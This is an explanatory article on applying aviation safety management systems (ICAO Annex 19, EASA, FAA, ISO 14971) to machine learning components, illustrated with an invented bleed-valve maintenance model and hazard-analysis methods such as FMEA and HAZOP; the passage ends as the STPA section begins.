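# Hazard Identification and Controls for Machine Learning Components in Safety Management Systems

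## Safety management systems and machine learning components

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and promoting safety among staff. Airlines, hospitals, railways and industrial plants run one. Civil aviation has the most developed SMS rules, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which states agree on aviation standards. Many organisations with an SMS now use machine learning components, which are system parts whose behaviour developers derive from data instead of writing as rules. Under an SMS, staff must treat any new component as a possible source of hazards and assess it before they rely on it.

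### The four parts of an SMS

ICAO's safety management standards are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the newest version of the text, which applies from 26 November 2026. States must require a safety management system (SMS) from airlines that fly internationally, the maintenance organisations that serve them, aircraft and engine manufacturers, air traffic service providers, certified aerodromes and some training organisations. The amendment added certified heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights to this list.

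ICAO divides an SMS into four components. The first, safety policy, objectives and resources, requires the organisation to name an accountable executive, appoint a safety manager, coordinate its emergency plans and keep an SMS manual. Its policy must also state when staff will not face discipline, because people who fear punishment are less likely to report their errors. The second, safety risk management, involves identifying hazards and assessing and controlling their risks. The third, safety assurance, involves measuring safety performance, managing change and maintaining the SMS. The fourth, safety promotion, consists of training and communication.

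Risk management produces the controls and assurance tests them. A published table that sets a hazard beside a control therefore does only the first half of the job. In an airline the second half takes up most of the daily work, as the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out, since manufacturers and regulators have already analysed the aircraft's hazards during certification. (Whether all this activity lowers accident rates is a separate, empirical question.)

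### One turn of the risk cycle

The airline, model and figures in this example are invented. Jet engines supply hot compressed air, known as bleed air, to pressurise the cabin and keep ice off the wings, and bleed valves regulate the flow. A valve that is starting to stick usually causes small changes in the pressure and temperature readings. The airline buys a machine learning model that uses these readings after each flight to estimate the probability that the valve will fail within the next 50 flights. If the estimate is low, the model recommends deferring the next inspection, and the maintenance engineer decides whether to do so.

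The cycle starts with the system description required by the amended Annex 19, including the points where the organisation depends on others. For the airline, this description covers the sensors, the model, the company that supplies and updates it, the screen that displays its advice, the engineer and the inspection schedule. It should also state the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, defined here by valve type, aircraft and route.

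The next step is to identify hazards. ICAO defines a hazard as "a condition or an object with the potential to cause or contribute to" an accident or incident involving an aircraft. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the main guide to applying the standards, illustrates the definition with a fifteen-knot wind. Such a wind improves take-off and landing performance when it blows straight down the runway, but is a hazard when it blows across the runway, because it can make the aircraft hard to control. If the aircraft went off the side of the runway, that would be a consequence of the hazard.

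ICAO warns that people often confuse hazards with their consequences, and the mistake is easy to make with software. If a model advises deferral for a bleed valve that is close to failure, that advice is the hazard, and the valve failing in flight is a consequence. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, such as the developers having few records of that type of valve. Risk is the predicted probability and severity of the consequences, and a control is a measure that lowers either one. In these terms, much of what people call an AI hazard is a cause of bad advice, or a reason why bad advice gets past the person who should catch it. ICAO's definition of a hazard is wide enough to include both, since either can "contribute". But an organisation still needs to know whether a control prevents bad advice or helps an engineer catch it.

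Annex 19 requires organisations to combine reactive and proactive methods of identifying hazards. Reactive identification traces accidents and incidents back to the conditions behind them. Proactive identification looks for hazards in minor events and ordinary operations, using audits, flight data and voluntary reports. The American national scheme for voluntary reports, which NASA runs, received more than 106,000 in 2023, according to the National Academies. Organisations should also examine changes before making them. When the invented airline does this, it should ask what happens if the model is wrong.

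The assessors then rate each consequence for likelihood and severity. ICAO offers an example matrix with five levels of each, which organisations may adapt:

| Likelihood | A: catastrophic | B: hazardous | C: major | D: minor | E: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: frequent | intolerable | intolerable | intolerable | tolerable | tolerable |
| 4: occasional | intolerable | intolerable | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable |
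| 3: remote | intolerable | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable | acceptable |
| 2: improbable | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 1: extremely improbable | tolerable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

An organisation must act at once on an intolerable risk or stop the activity, while a manager may have to decide whether to accept a tolerable one. Suppose the airline judges that losing bleed air from both engines at altitude would be "hazardous", the level that includes serious injury and a large reduction in safety margins. If wrong deferrals lead to this occasionally, the risk is rated 4B, which is intolerable, and the airline may not continue as it is. If the likelihood is remote, the rating is 3B, which is tolerable, and the airline may continue.

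Much therefore depends on one step of likelihood, and for a new model there is little evidence to base it on. ICAO suggests first asking whether similar events have happened before, and its "improbable" row covers events "not known to have occurred". A model in its first month of service has caused no known events. An assessor who took the wording literally would enter 2B, even though the clean record shows only that the model is new. ICAO tells assessors to consider the quality of their data and accepts expert judgement where numbers are missing, but entering that judgement in the matrix does not make it more reliable.

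### Choosing and checking controls

ICAO sorts controls into three strategies, which it does not rank: avoiding the activity, reducing the frequency or the harm, and isolating the effects or adding redundancy. Occupational safety does rank controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the federal occupational safety research institute NIOSH, sets out the ranking for American workplaces, generally from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. According to NIOSH, the top three work better because they need little human action to take effect. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes a similar order for design engineers: design for minimum risk, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then procedures and training.

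NIOSH had toxic chemicals and sharp tools in mind, but most of the hierarchy applies reasonably well to advisory software by analogy. The airline could eliminate the hazard by not using the model for deferrals, or substitute a simple pressure alarm whose behaviour engineers can fully check. As an engineering control, the software could withhold deferral advice for any valve that is outside the model's stated range or past a fixed number of flights since its last inspection. Administrative controls would include requiring a second engineer to sign each deferral and providing a course on the model's limits. Protective equipment has no obvious counterpart.

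Training is thus near the bottom of both rankings, yet the four-row table of Ziakkas and colleagues lists it as the control for automation bias. A low-ranked control can still be useful, but it depends on people doing the right thing each time, so an organisation should have a reason for not using something higher up. There may be a good one, since ICAO also asks organisations to weigh cost, practicality, durability and the chance that a control creates new hazards. For example, a hard limit on deferrals would make engineers open up sound valves, and any work on an engine can introduce a maintenance error.

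Once a control is in place, assurance begins. ICAO is frank that controls do not always achieve what the organisation intended, and it asks for audits and for safety performance indicators, figures that staff track over time. The airline might track in-flight bleed faults per 10,000 flights, and how often engineers overrule the model. Monitoring should also pick up what the organisational scholar Scott Snook named practical drift, the gradual departure of daily work from the way its designers planned it. Engineers who stop looking at the pressure chart because the advice is usually right are drifting in this sense. (Model drift, which comes up below, is something else: there the people may do exactly what they did before.)

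The last step is the management of change. ICAO lists new technology, a new operating environment, the departure of key staff and new regulations among the events likely to start a formal review. The reviewers look for new hazards and check whether the change weakens any existing control. The cycle then starts again with a revised description of the system.

### How a machine learning component comes into service

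The bleed-valve model begins as a general formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its developers collect the sensor histories of 10,000 valves, along with the ground truth for each, which is the confirmed record of whether the valve later failed. They use 8,000 of these histories for training. The formula produces an estimate for each valve, and a program compares the estimates with the ground truth and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times, without anyone specifying what a sticking valve looks like.

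The developers keep the other 2,000 histories out of training and use them for testing, because a model can do very well on cases it has already seen. In the invented test, 40 of the 2,000 valves failed. The model flagged 36 of them, or 90%, and missed 4. It also flagged 98 of the 1,960 valves that did not fail. The developers can shift this balance by moving the threshold, which is the probability above which the model flags a valve for inspection. A lower threshold catches more faults but causes more needless inspections. The 90% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 failures, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

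The airline then uses the model with its parameters fixed. If it had followed the model's advice in the test, it would have deferred 1,866 inspections and been wrong about 4 of them, roughly one in 470. This impressive record also affects how people treat the advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss problems the system did not flag. For example, an engineer who has signed several hundred sound deferrals might sign the next one without opening the pressure chart, which clearly shows the valve sticking.

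Model drift is the loss of a fixed model's accuracy because the data, or the relationships in the data, have changed since training. For example, if the valve manufacturer switches to a new seal material that wears in a different pattern, a model that used to catch 90% of faults might catch only 70%, even though its parameters are the same. A small change can be enough to cause drift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone race in which a learned controller beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

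Data bias is a systematic difference between the data used to build a model and the conditions or people it will be used for. The developers of the bleed-valve model took their histories from long-haul aircraft based in northern Europe, but the airline also uses the model on short desert routes, where sand and frequent engine starts wear the valves differently. This bias is present from the first day of use, unlike drift, which develops over time. The test would not reveal it because the test histories came from the same long-haul aircraft.

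### Three assumptions under strain

The risk cycle was developed around equipment and procedures, and some of its assumptions fit learned components badly. One is that somebody has specified how each part should behave, so that an auditor can check its actual behavior against the specification. Ordinary software already causes difficulty here. The National Academies observe that software, which does not wear out or break, keeps doing exactly what its program dictates, even in a setting its designers never intended or when the specification is wrong. Current safety data are poor at exposing either problem. The bleed-valve model does not even have a full specification. The airline has a set of examples and a target score, and neither determines what the right advice was for a particular valve on a given night.

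Another assumption is that staff can see and count failures. Flight data programmes mostly look for exceedances, which are readings outside a set limit, such as too high an airspeed on approach. Voluntary reports depend on a person noticing that something is off. A wrong "defer" breaches no limit and looks the same on the screen as a right one. When the engineer follows the advice and defers an inspection, nobody opens the valve, so the airline learns the valve's true condition late or never. The airline would therefore learn about needless inspections sooner than about dangerous deferrals.

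The cycle also relies on someone announcing a change, although Annex 19 requires a process to identify any change that may affect safety risk. ICAO warns that "small incremental changes often go unnoticed" even though together they can matter a great deal, but the events on its list are mostly ones that a manager decides on or at least hears about. A new seal material, a shift in the route network or a recalibrated sensor can alter the model's accuracy even if nobody modifies the model. The purchasing department that approved the seal would have recorded a change to a valve and would have had no reason to tell the people responsible for the software.

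## Published tables and rules that pair hazards with controls

A safety manager who has to assess the bleed-valve model does not start from a blank page. Researchers, industry bodies and regulators have published lists of what can go wrong with machine learning components and what an organisation should do about each item. One of the shortest is the work of three authors from a British university, a Greek airline and an American university. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, set four hazards beside four kinds of control:

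| Hazard | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying too much on AI advice | Training and reinforced operating procedures |
| Algorithmic drift | Gradual loss of accuracy | Continuous validation |
| Data bias | Skewed operational inputs | Data governance |
| Role ambiguity | Unclear authority to decide | Clearer policy |

### The four rows

Both controls for automation bias act on people. Ziakkas and colleagues want training to cover the limits of AI systems and to include exercises with ambiguous or conflicting recommendations. At the invented airline, reinforcing procedures could mean a written rule that the engineer opens the pressure chart before looking at the model's advice. Ziakkas and colleagues also argue that aviation training needs a complete rethink rather than incremental updates. If they are right, many airlines would still have to build the training listed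 in the first row, and only experiments can show whether it would reduce the bias.

They call model drift "algorithmic drift", and continuous validation means checking repeatedly, during use, that the model still performs as it did at approval. Elsewhere in the paper they link drift to adaptive learning, in which models keep changing after release. The bleed-valve model never changes, but it still loses accuracy when the manufacturer switches to a new seal. Continuous validation suits both kinds of model. Staff would test an adaptive model by running the old and new versions on the same valves, and a fixed model by comparing its results on last year's valves and this year's. Both tests require knowing the valves' actual condition, which a deferred inspection doesn't reveal, so the airline would have to open a sample of the valves that the model had passed as sound. The table gives no sample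 size, interval or pass mark.

The third row is harder to interpret. "Skewed operational inputs" could refer to the sensor readings that reach the model in service or to the past records that developers trained it on. Data governance covers both in principle, since it consists of rules and records for how an organisation specifies, collects, labels, checks, stores and changes data. For the bleed-valve model, good records would show a careful reader that the desert routes are missing. Somebody would then have to collect desert histories or keep the model off those routes, because the record alone changes nothing. (In ICAO's terms, both drift and bias are closer to causes than to hazards.)

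For role ambiguity, the paper recommends a safety policy that defines what the AI may do, sets out who is responsible for what and leaves safety-critical decisions to people. It adds a checklist called FAIR³, which covers functionality, authority, information, responsibility and resilience. At the airline, such a policy might settle who may overrule the model and whether the engineer who signed a wrong deferral, the manager who bought the software or the supplier answers for it. Assigning the decision to the engineer does not give her enough time or information to make it well, though the "information" item in FAIR³ at least prompts someone to ask about this.

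### How the table came about, and the case for keeping SMS

Ziakkas and colleagues built the table by reviewing the literature on aviation safety, human factors, automation and AI, then examining ICAO, FAA and European regulatory texts for assumptions about predictable systems and accountable people. They sorted the results under the four SMS components. They used practices that Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and Sky Express had reported as illustrations, and do not claim that these generalise. Sky Express employs one of the authors.

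They place their method among approaches to complex systems "where experimental or quantitative methods are not yet feasible". That seems too pessimistic for at least two of the rows, because an experimenter can show people wrong advice and count how many follow it, and a developer can score a model on new data. They take it as a sign of feasibility that the airlines in their examples "have planned and begun" to bring AI into their oversight, but an airline can run a programme for years without learning whether its controls reduce errors.

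The paper argues more broadly that organisations should adapt their SMS rather than replace it. It says an SMS assumes predictable behaviour, stable boundaries between functions and clear human responsibility, and that AI makes all of these harder to rely on. Yet each component of an SMS can still accommodate AI. Policy can set out who has authority, risk management can cover hazards that arise between people and software, assurance can track both, and promotion can teach staff to question outputs. The paper also gives a practical reason: methods for certifying AI are still developing, while airlines already have an SMS and can use it now.

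This is a reasonable case for starting with the SMS, but a weaker case that the SMS will be enough, because the paper does not compare it with an alternative such as stricter certification before release. Some of the paper's proposed additions also need care. For example, it recommends tracking how often staff override the AI, as an early warning. If overrides of the bleed-valve model fall from 8% to 2% in a year, the model may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped looking at the chart. The airline could tell which only by checking some of the accepted advice against the valves.

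### A longer list from an industry forum

Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) has 40 rows, compared with four in Ziakkas and colleagues. The Foundation, an international non-profit, held a two-day forum in Brussels in the summer of 2026 with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the European Regions Airline Association. About 240 people attended from regulators, airlines, manufacturers, air traffic services, airports, research organisations and technology firms. More than 700 had joined a webinar in April. The Foundation calls the result a discussion paper and states that the entries are neither guidance nor consensus positions of the participating organisations.

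Most of the discussion concerned AI that helps safety staff analyse reports and flight data. Of the 40 rows, 16 describe opportunities and 24 describe difficulties, and many of the safeguards listed beside the difficulties would also suit a maintenance model. For drift, the Foundation lists version control, performance monitoring, scheduled reviews, fresh validation after significant changes in operations or data, retraining triggers, and retirement criteria. A retraining trigger is a condition that sends the model back to its developers, such as two missed valve failures in a quarter or a new part number in the stores catalogue. The new seal would set off the part-number trigger, provided the purchasing department knows the trigger exists. A retirement criterion is a condition under which the airline stops using the model. It helps to agree on both before the model enters service, because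 a manager who has already cut the inspection budget will find it harder to set strict conditions.

Local validation is another control that the four-row table lacks. A model that works at one airport may fail at another, so the Foundation advises organisations to test it in each environment before they widen its use. It also suggests running a new tool alongside the existing process at first, which would solve the ground truth problem until the deferrals begin. If engineers go on opening every valve on schedule during a six-month trial on the desert routes, the airline can compare the model's advice with what they find, and no aircraft flies with a wrongly deferred inspection.

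The Foundation distinguishes three problems that are often grouped together as "data bias". Records may leave out part of the operation, in which case users should be able to see the gaps before they draw conclusions. Data may arrive late or corrupted, which calls for automatic alerts. Past reports may reflect reporting habits more than actual danger. An airport where staff report every minor event can look worse than one where they report little, so the Foundation warns against comparing airports without allowing for differences in reporting culture, traffic and fleet.

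Its treatment of overreliance is more mixed. One safeguard requires a human to review AI output before it leads to a safety action, "to preserve expertise and prevent automation bias". But automation bias causes harm during this kind of review, and a second engineer who sees the same advice on the same screen may simply agree with it too. Other rows seem more promising because they change the software. Designers can make it report low confidence and pass the case to a person, and they can test with real users whether the screen encourages blind acceptance. In the NIOSH ranking, these are closer to engineering controls, although they still need a person to respond.

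To address unclear roles, the Foundation wants owners named before deployment for model performance, data quality, human review, escalation, decisions and corrective action. This is more specific than "clearer policy", and an auditor could check it quickly. Ziakkas and colleagues, who write about human-AI teaming, want safety promotion to stress shared responsibility between people and AI, with accountability resting on the organisation and its staff. But the Foundation warns against calling AI a teammate, because users may then credit it with judgement it does not have. On this view, the language of teamwork could add to the ambiguity that the fourth row is meant to remove.

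### EASA's three safety objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and proposes aviation safety rules for the EU, has a more detailed scheme than either list. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning, which shows companies what the agency is likely to ask for. Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, who keeps full authority. Level 2 systems can decide and act automatically, but a person can step in at any point. The bleed-valve model would be Level 1 because it supports a decision that the engineer makes.

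Aviation engineers traditionally estimate failure probabilities only for hardware. They rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out of software. This approach does not suit a learned model, because its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time. EASA therefore asks how often the model will be wrong and in what way.

Objective SA-01 requires a pre-approval safety assessment that covers whatever the machine learning introduces. The applicant lists the component's failure modes and how staff or software would detect each one. For the bleed-valve model, the failure modes might be a missed fault, a false alarm and no output. The applicant then chooses performance measures and converts them into a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur.

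In the invented test, the model missed 4 of the 40 failing valves (10%), but the 95% interval allows for a miss rate as high as 23%, or about 9 valves. A conservative assessor would use the 23% rate.

EASA also asks for a margin to cover the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on the data it learned from and its expected error on new data. In symbols:

*E*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>in</sub> + gap

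*E*<sub>in</sub> is the measured error on known data and *E*<sub>out</sub> the expected error in use. Developers cannot observe *E*<sub>out</sub> directly, so they look for an upper bound on the gap between the two and add it to *E*<sub>in</sub>. EASA notes that such errors are averages. For example, if one valve failure in eight happens on desert routes, a model could miss 5% of failures elsewhere and 45% in the desert and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. EASA asks applicants to find the regions where errors cluster and deal with them, such as by limiting the model's use there.

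The assessment then covers the rest of the system. Conventional software that runs after the model, such as a rule that orders an inspection whenever the pressure falls below a set limit, may catch some of the model's errors. Engineers might also add a second model as a backup, but EASA warns them to check that the two models' errors are uncorrelated. Two models that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If both were trained on the same histories and miss the same valves, they would together still miss 10%. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis remains difficult and needs more research.

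SA-01 also covers inputs from outside the operational design domain. EASA expects the system to detect them and to have functions that keep the operation safe when they occur. It considers this fairly simple for tables of numbers and much harder for images or language. The bleed-valve software could easily reject an unknown valve type or a temperature beyond the tested range. It would probably not detect the new seal, because seal material is not one of the model's inputs and the readings could all stay within their usual limits.

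Two further objectives cover monitoring after approval. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data to record so that staff can spot worsening performance and check that the design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, the applicant sets measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. For example, the airline and its supplier might aim to flag 90% of failing valves, review the figure every 12 months and suspend deferrals if it drops below 80%. EASA lets the applicant choose the numbers but requires it to do so in advance, which gives an auditor something definite to check.

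Issue 2 left a gap for the organisations most likely to buy such a model. Airline operations, maintenance and aerodromes lacked the established methods for the initial assessment that aircraft designers and air traffic services already had. EASA planned to develop an AI-specific process for these three areas later.

EASA's strictest control was to say that it would not at first accept machine learning components containing items at development assurance level A or B, or at the corresponding levels in air traffic management. Aviation assigns these levels according to how bad a failure could be, with level A for catastrophic effects and level B for hazardous ones. EASA cited limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of its objectives. This exclusion counts as elimination in the NIOSH ranking, and it works even if no one understands how the models fail.

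### From the concept paper to a proposed rule

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, makes Issue 2 the basis of the work. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviation needs its own rules because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the Act mostly leaves civil aviation to its own legislation, while applying its full high-risk rules directly to medical devices.

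The proposal keeps much of the 2024 scheme. In comments that the trade publisher Halldale printed in *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would still limit the criticality of AI systems at first. Organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, set measurable performance indicators and keep records that investigators can trace. The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and release the new version through a controlled, documented change.

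The bar stops a model from drifting by altering itself between inspections, so the version in service is the one that was tested. It does not prevent drift caused by changes in the world, and it may make monitoring more important, because a fixed model cannot adjust to the new seal until somebody notices the loss of accuracy and retrains it. The bar also brings AI updates back within the management of change.

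Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show overreliance moving from the scheme's ethics assessment to its human factors requirements. It now sits alongside interface design and error management, where designers can do more about it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

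Another passage in that paper is harder to reconcile with this warning. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An airline could argue that its engineers verify every deferral, but if the model's good record has made them less careful, automation bias could weaken the check that excused the tool from qualification. An authority would want evidence that the verification happens, such as a log of how often engineers open the pressure chart.

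The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's upper category of Level 2 conflicts with this because it gives the AI partial authority. The association also considers systems that nobody can trace or understand unsuitable for safety-critical work.

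In June 2026, Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) extended the guidance to Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. A new Level 0 covers automated information work with no direct user and no link to a decision.

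*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters on the blog mefby, describes another change, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 allowed no such reductions for items within machine learning components. The idea has some logic, since refusing a useful system also means losing its safety benefit. But the estimate of that benefit would become part of the safety case, and an applicant would have good reason to estimate it generously.

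None of this is final. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but the proposal had not appeared as of September. Airlines and maintenance firms have the most to gain from it because they were the ones without an established method in 2024.

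### The American and medical approaches

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is less detailed. It sets out principles and priorities but has no equivalent of SA-01 to SA-03. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation requirements, begin with lower-risk uses and extend AI as experience grows. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and treats their assurance as different problems. EASA's proposal prohibits learning AI in safety-related systems. The FAA also tells developers to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible, a position closer to the Flight Safety Foundation's than to that of Ziakkas and colleagues.

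ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. In 2023, the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published a companion guide for machine learning, 34971. It keeps the same process and helps manufacturers look for problems such as poor data, bias, overtrust (its term for relying too heavily on a device) and systems that adapt in use.

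The standard differs from the aviation tables in how it treats a chosen control. Manufacturers must consider safe design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and only then safety information and, where appropriate, training. They must also verify both that the control is in place and that it is effective. Suppose a manufacturer adds a warning to software that reads chest X-rays, telling doctors that it performs poorly on images from portable scanners. A screenshot would prove that the warning exists, but to show that it works, the manufacturer would need something like a user test in which doctors see the software's wrong readings of those images, with and without the warning.

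If the airline in the bleed-valve case applied the same rule, it would have to show that engineers catch more wrong deferrals after the training course than before it. An attendance list would no longer be enough. However, the standard places its duties on manufacturers. A hospital that buys the X-ray software may use it on different patients, with different scanners and busier staff, so it will need its own evidence that the warning still works.

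### How far expert agreement goes

The lists overlap considerably. They include excessive trust in AI and data that do not match the setting as hazards, and monitoring after release as a control. A safety manager would find it hard to justify a hazard log that omitted drift.

The agreement is less independent than it looks because the documents draw on one another. Ziakkas and colleagues drew on ICAO, FAA and EASA documents, the Flight Safety Foundation refers readers to EASA's work on trustworthiness, and EASA based its proposal on its own concept paper. None of these aviation documents reports a trial that compares errors with and without a control. EASA acknowledges that much remains to be learned and expects good practice for continuous safety assessment to emerge from experience in service.

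A published table can also pair a hazard with controls that don't address it. In the Flight Safety Foundation's list, the row about AI outputs that nobody can trace or explain repeats the cybersecurity safeguards from four rows earlier word for word, presumably because of a copying error. An airline that adopted the row as printed would have access controls, audit logs and protection against tampering, but might still be unable to tell an investigator why the model advised deferring an inspection.

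## Hazard analysis methods applied to machine learning

An airline can identify hazards from its own system, which engineers call hazard analysis, instead of relying on somebody else's list. In the functional safety assessments that the National Academies describe, this step comes before rating risks, choosing mitigations or writing safety requirements. Much of the published work on hazard analysis for machine learning adapts one of three older methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) from what flows between them, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the decisions that keep the system safe.

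### FMEA: part by part

Analysts doing an FMEA take one part at a time. They list its failure modes, which are the ways it can fail, and trace the effect of each on the next level of the system and then on the whole. They usually add the likely cause and how staff would notice. The method goes back to military projects of the 1940s and the Apollo missions, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recount in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). A fragment for the bleed-valve system might look like this:

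| Part | Failure mode | Next effect | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | Reads steady while the pressure fluctuates | Model receives a healthy-looking history | Faulty valve may stay in service |
| Data link | Loses one flight's readings | Model works from an older history | Advice lags behind the valve's condition |
| Model | Estimate too low for a failing valve | Screen shows "defer" | Faulty valve may stay in service |
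| Screen | Shows advice for the other engine | Engineer defers the wrong inspection | Faulty valve may stay in service |

The rows for the sensor, the link and the screen are useful because each identifies a specific fault that someone can check for. The model's row is correct but provides almost no information. A pressure sensor wears out in a few known ways, whereas "estimate too low" covers every wrong deferral the model could recommend, whatever the reason.

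One way to avoid this problem is to analyse how the model was developed. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies FMEA to the training process. It notes that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, already describes the need to analyse off-line training. Carter, Chan and two co-authors start earlier, with the data, in an article in Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). They propose that, before any data is collected, analysts consider how an error or gap in each planned source, signal and attribute would affect the model. They use an existing computer vision table with 1,469 entries as a template.

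For the bleed-valve model, one entry might list the northern European long-haul fleet as a source, the absence of sand as the gap, and underestimated wear on desert routes as the effect. The supplier could then have looked for desert histories at the start. Carter and his co-authors offer the idea to the safety profession for discussion and report no trial of it.

FMEA has two further limits. The aerospace guideline ARP 4761, which the Journal of System Safety article quotes, describes it as typically a way to find the effects of single failures, and a new seal combined with an inattentive engineer makes two. It also needs something to fail. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), a comparison of methods for ships that people supervise from shore, marks FMEA as not covering hazards that arise without a malfunction, and HAZOP as covering them. (This was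 a preliminary judgement by experts, who did not rate how well each method does the job.)

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) focuses on hazards that arise without a malfunction. It sorts a component's hazardous outputs into four modes, based on whether testing had led developers to expect such performance and whether the output was accurate. In two of these modes, the output is accurate. For example, a lane-keeping system may correctly measure its distance from an old lane marking that no longer applies, and so steer the car out of its lane. In another example, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is often the best move. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right.

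The bleed-valve model could contribute to an accident in the same way. Suppose it correctly estimates that a valve has a 1% chance of failing within the next 50 flights, and a planner uses that figure to put off the inspection for 120 flights. An FMEA of the model would not record this as a failure because the estimate is correct.

Smith and colleagues suggest that better training data and testing may be enough to control the expected failure modes, while the unexpected ones depend more on monitoring during use and on backup functions. They intend their list of modes to complement an FMEA and say that it is incomplete. They also leave interactions between components out of scope, which is a serious omission for the airline because automation bias is an interaction between the advice and the engineer.

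### HAZOP: guide words applied to flows

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) breaks it into four steps. First, the organisation sets the scope and forms a team of experts. The team then divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and draws the flows between them. Next, it combines short guide words such as "no", "less", "part of" and "other than" with attributes of each node to imagine deviations from the design. In a chemical plant, for example, combining "less" with "flow" might suggest that too little coolant reaches a reactor. Finally, the team looks for the hazards, causes and mitigations of each deviation.

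Applied to the bleed-valve system, the same words produce a different list from the FMEA:

| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings to model | Part of | Some flights are missing | Short stops leave no time to upload |
| Readings to model | Other than | Readings come from a valve unlike those in training | New seal material |
| Advice to engineer | Late | Advice arrives after she has decided | Slow processing |
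| Advice to engineer | More | More advice than she can check in a shift | Airline adds aircraft to the scheme |

An FMEA could easily miss the cases in the second and fourth rows, because the sensors, link, model and screen all work in both. The guide word only prompts the question, though. "Other than" leads to the new seal only if someone in the room knows that purchasing changed it, so the airline should invite someone from purchasing.

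Qi and colleagues adapted the method for learned components and tried it on an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. They analysed the whole system, then the development of the model, then the model's internal layers. They redefined some existing guide words, so that "less" refers to an amount of data instead of a volume of water, and added others such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for interference by an attacker. At the system level, they used "no action" to identify an erratic trajectory caused by missing camera data, with acoustic guidance as a possible backup. At the development level, they used "wrong label" to identify low prediction accuracy, which checking the labels could mitigate.

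The results are less informative inside the model. One entry attributes wrong outputs to too few layers and proposes a deeper network as the remedy, which a developer could confirm or refute only by building and testing that network. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of guide words is quite subjective, and that their way of linking the levels works only when analysts happen to use the same words at each level.

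HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent, and a machine learning component has no complete specification to deviate from. A team can agree that a missing reading is a deviation, but may not agree on whether a particular "defer" output is one. More data would not complete the specification because, as the National Academies point out, nobody can collect examples of every combination of inputs.

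### STPA: decisions in a control loop

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s because she thought methods based on component failure no longer worked for complex systems. In her account, accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component does what its designers intended. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this as "component reliability is not safety" and cites the crash of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. STPA has four steps, which the bleed-valve case can illustrate in order, again with all details invented.

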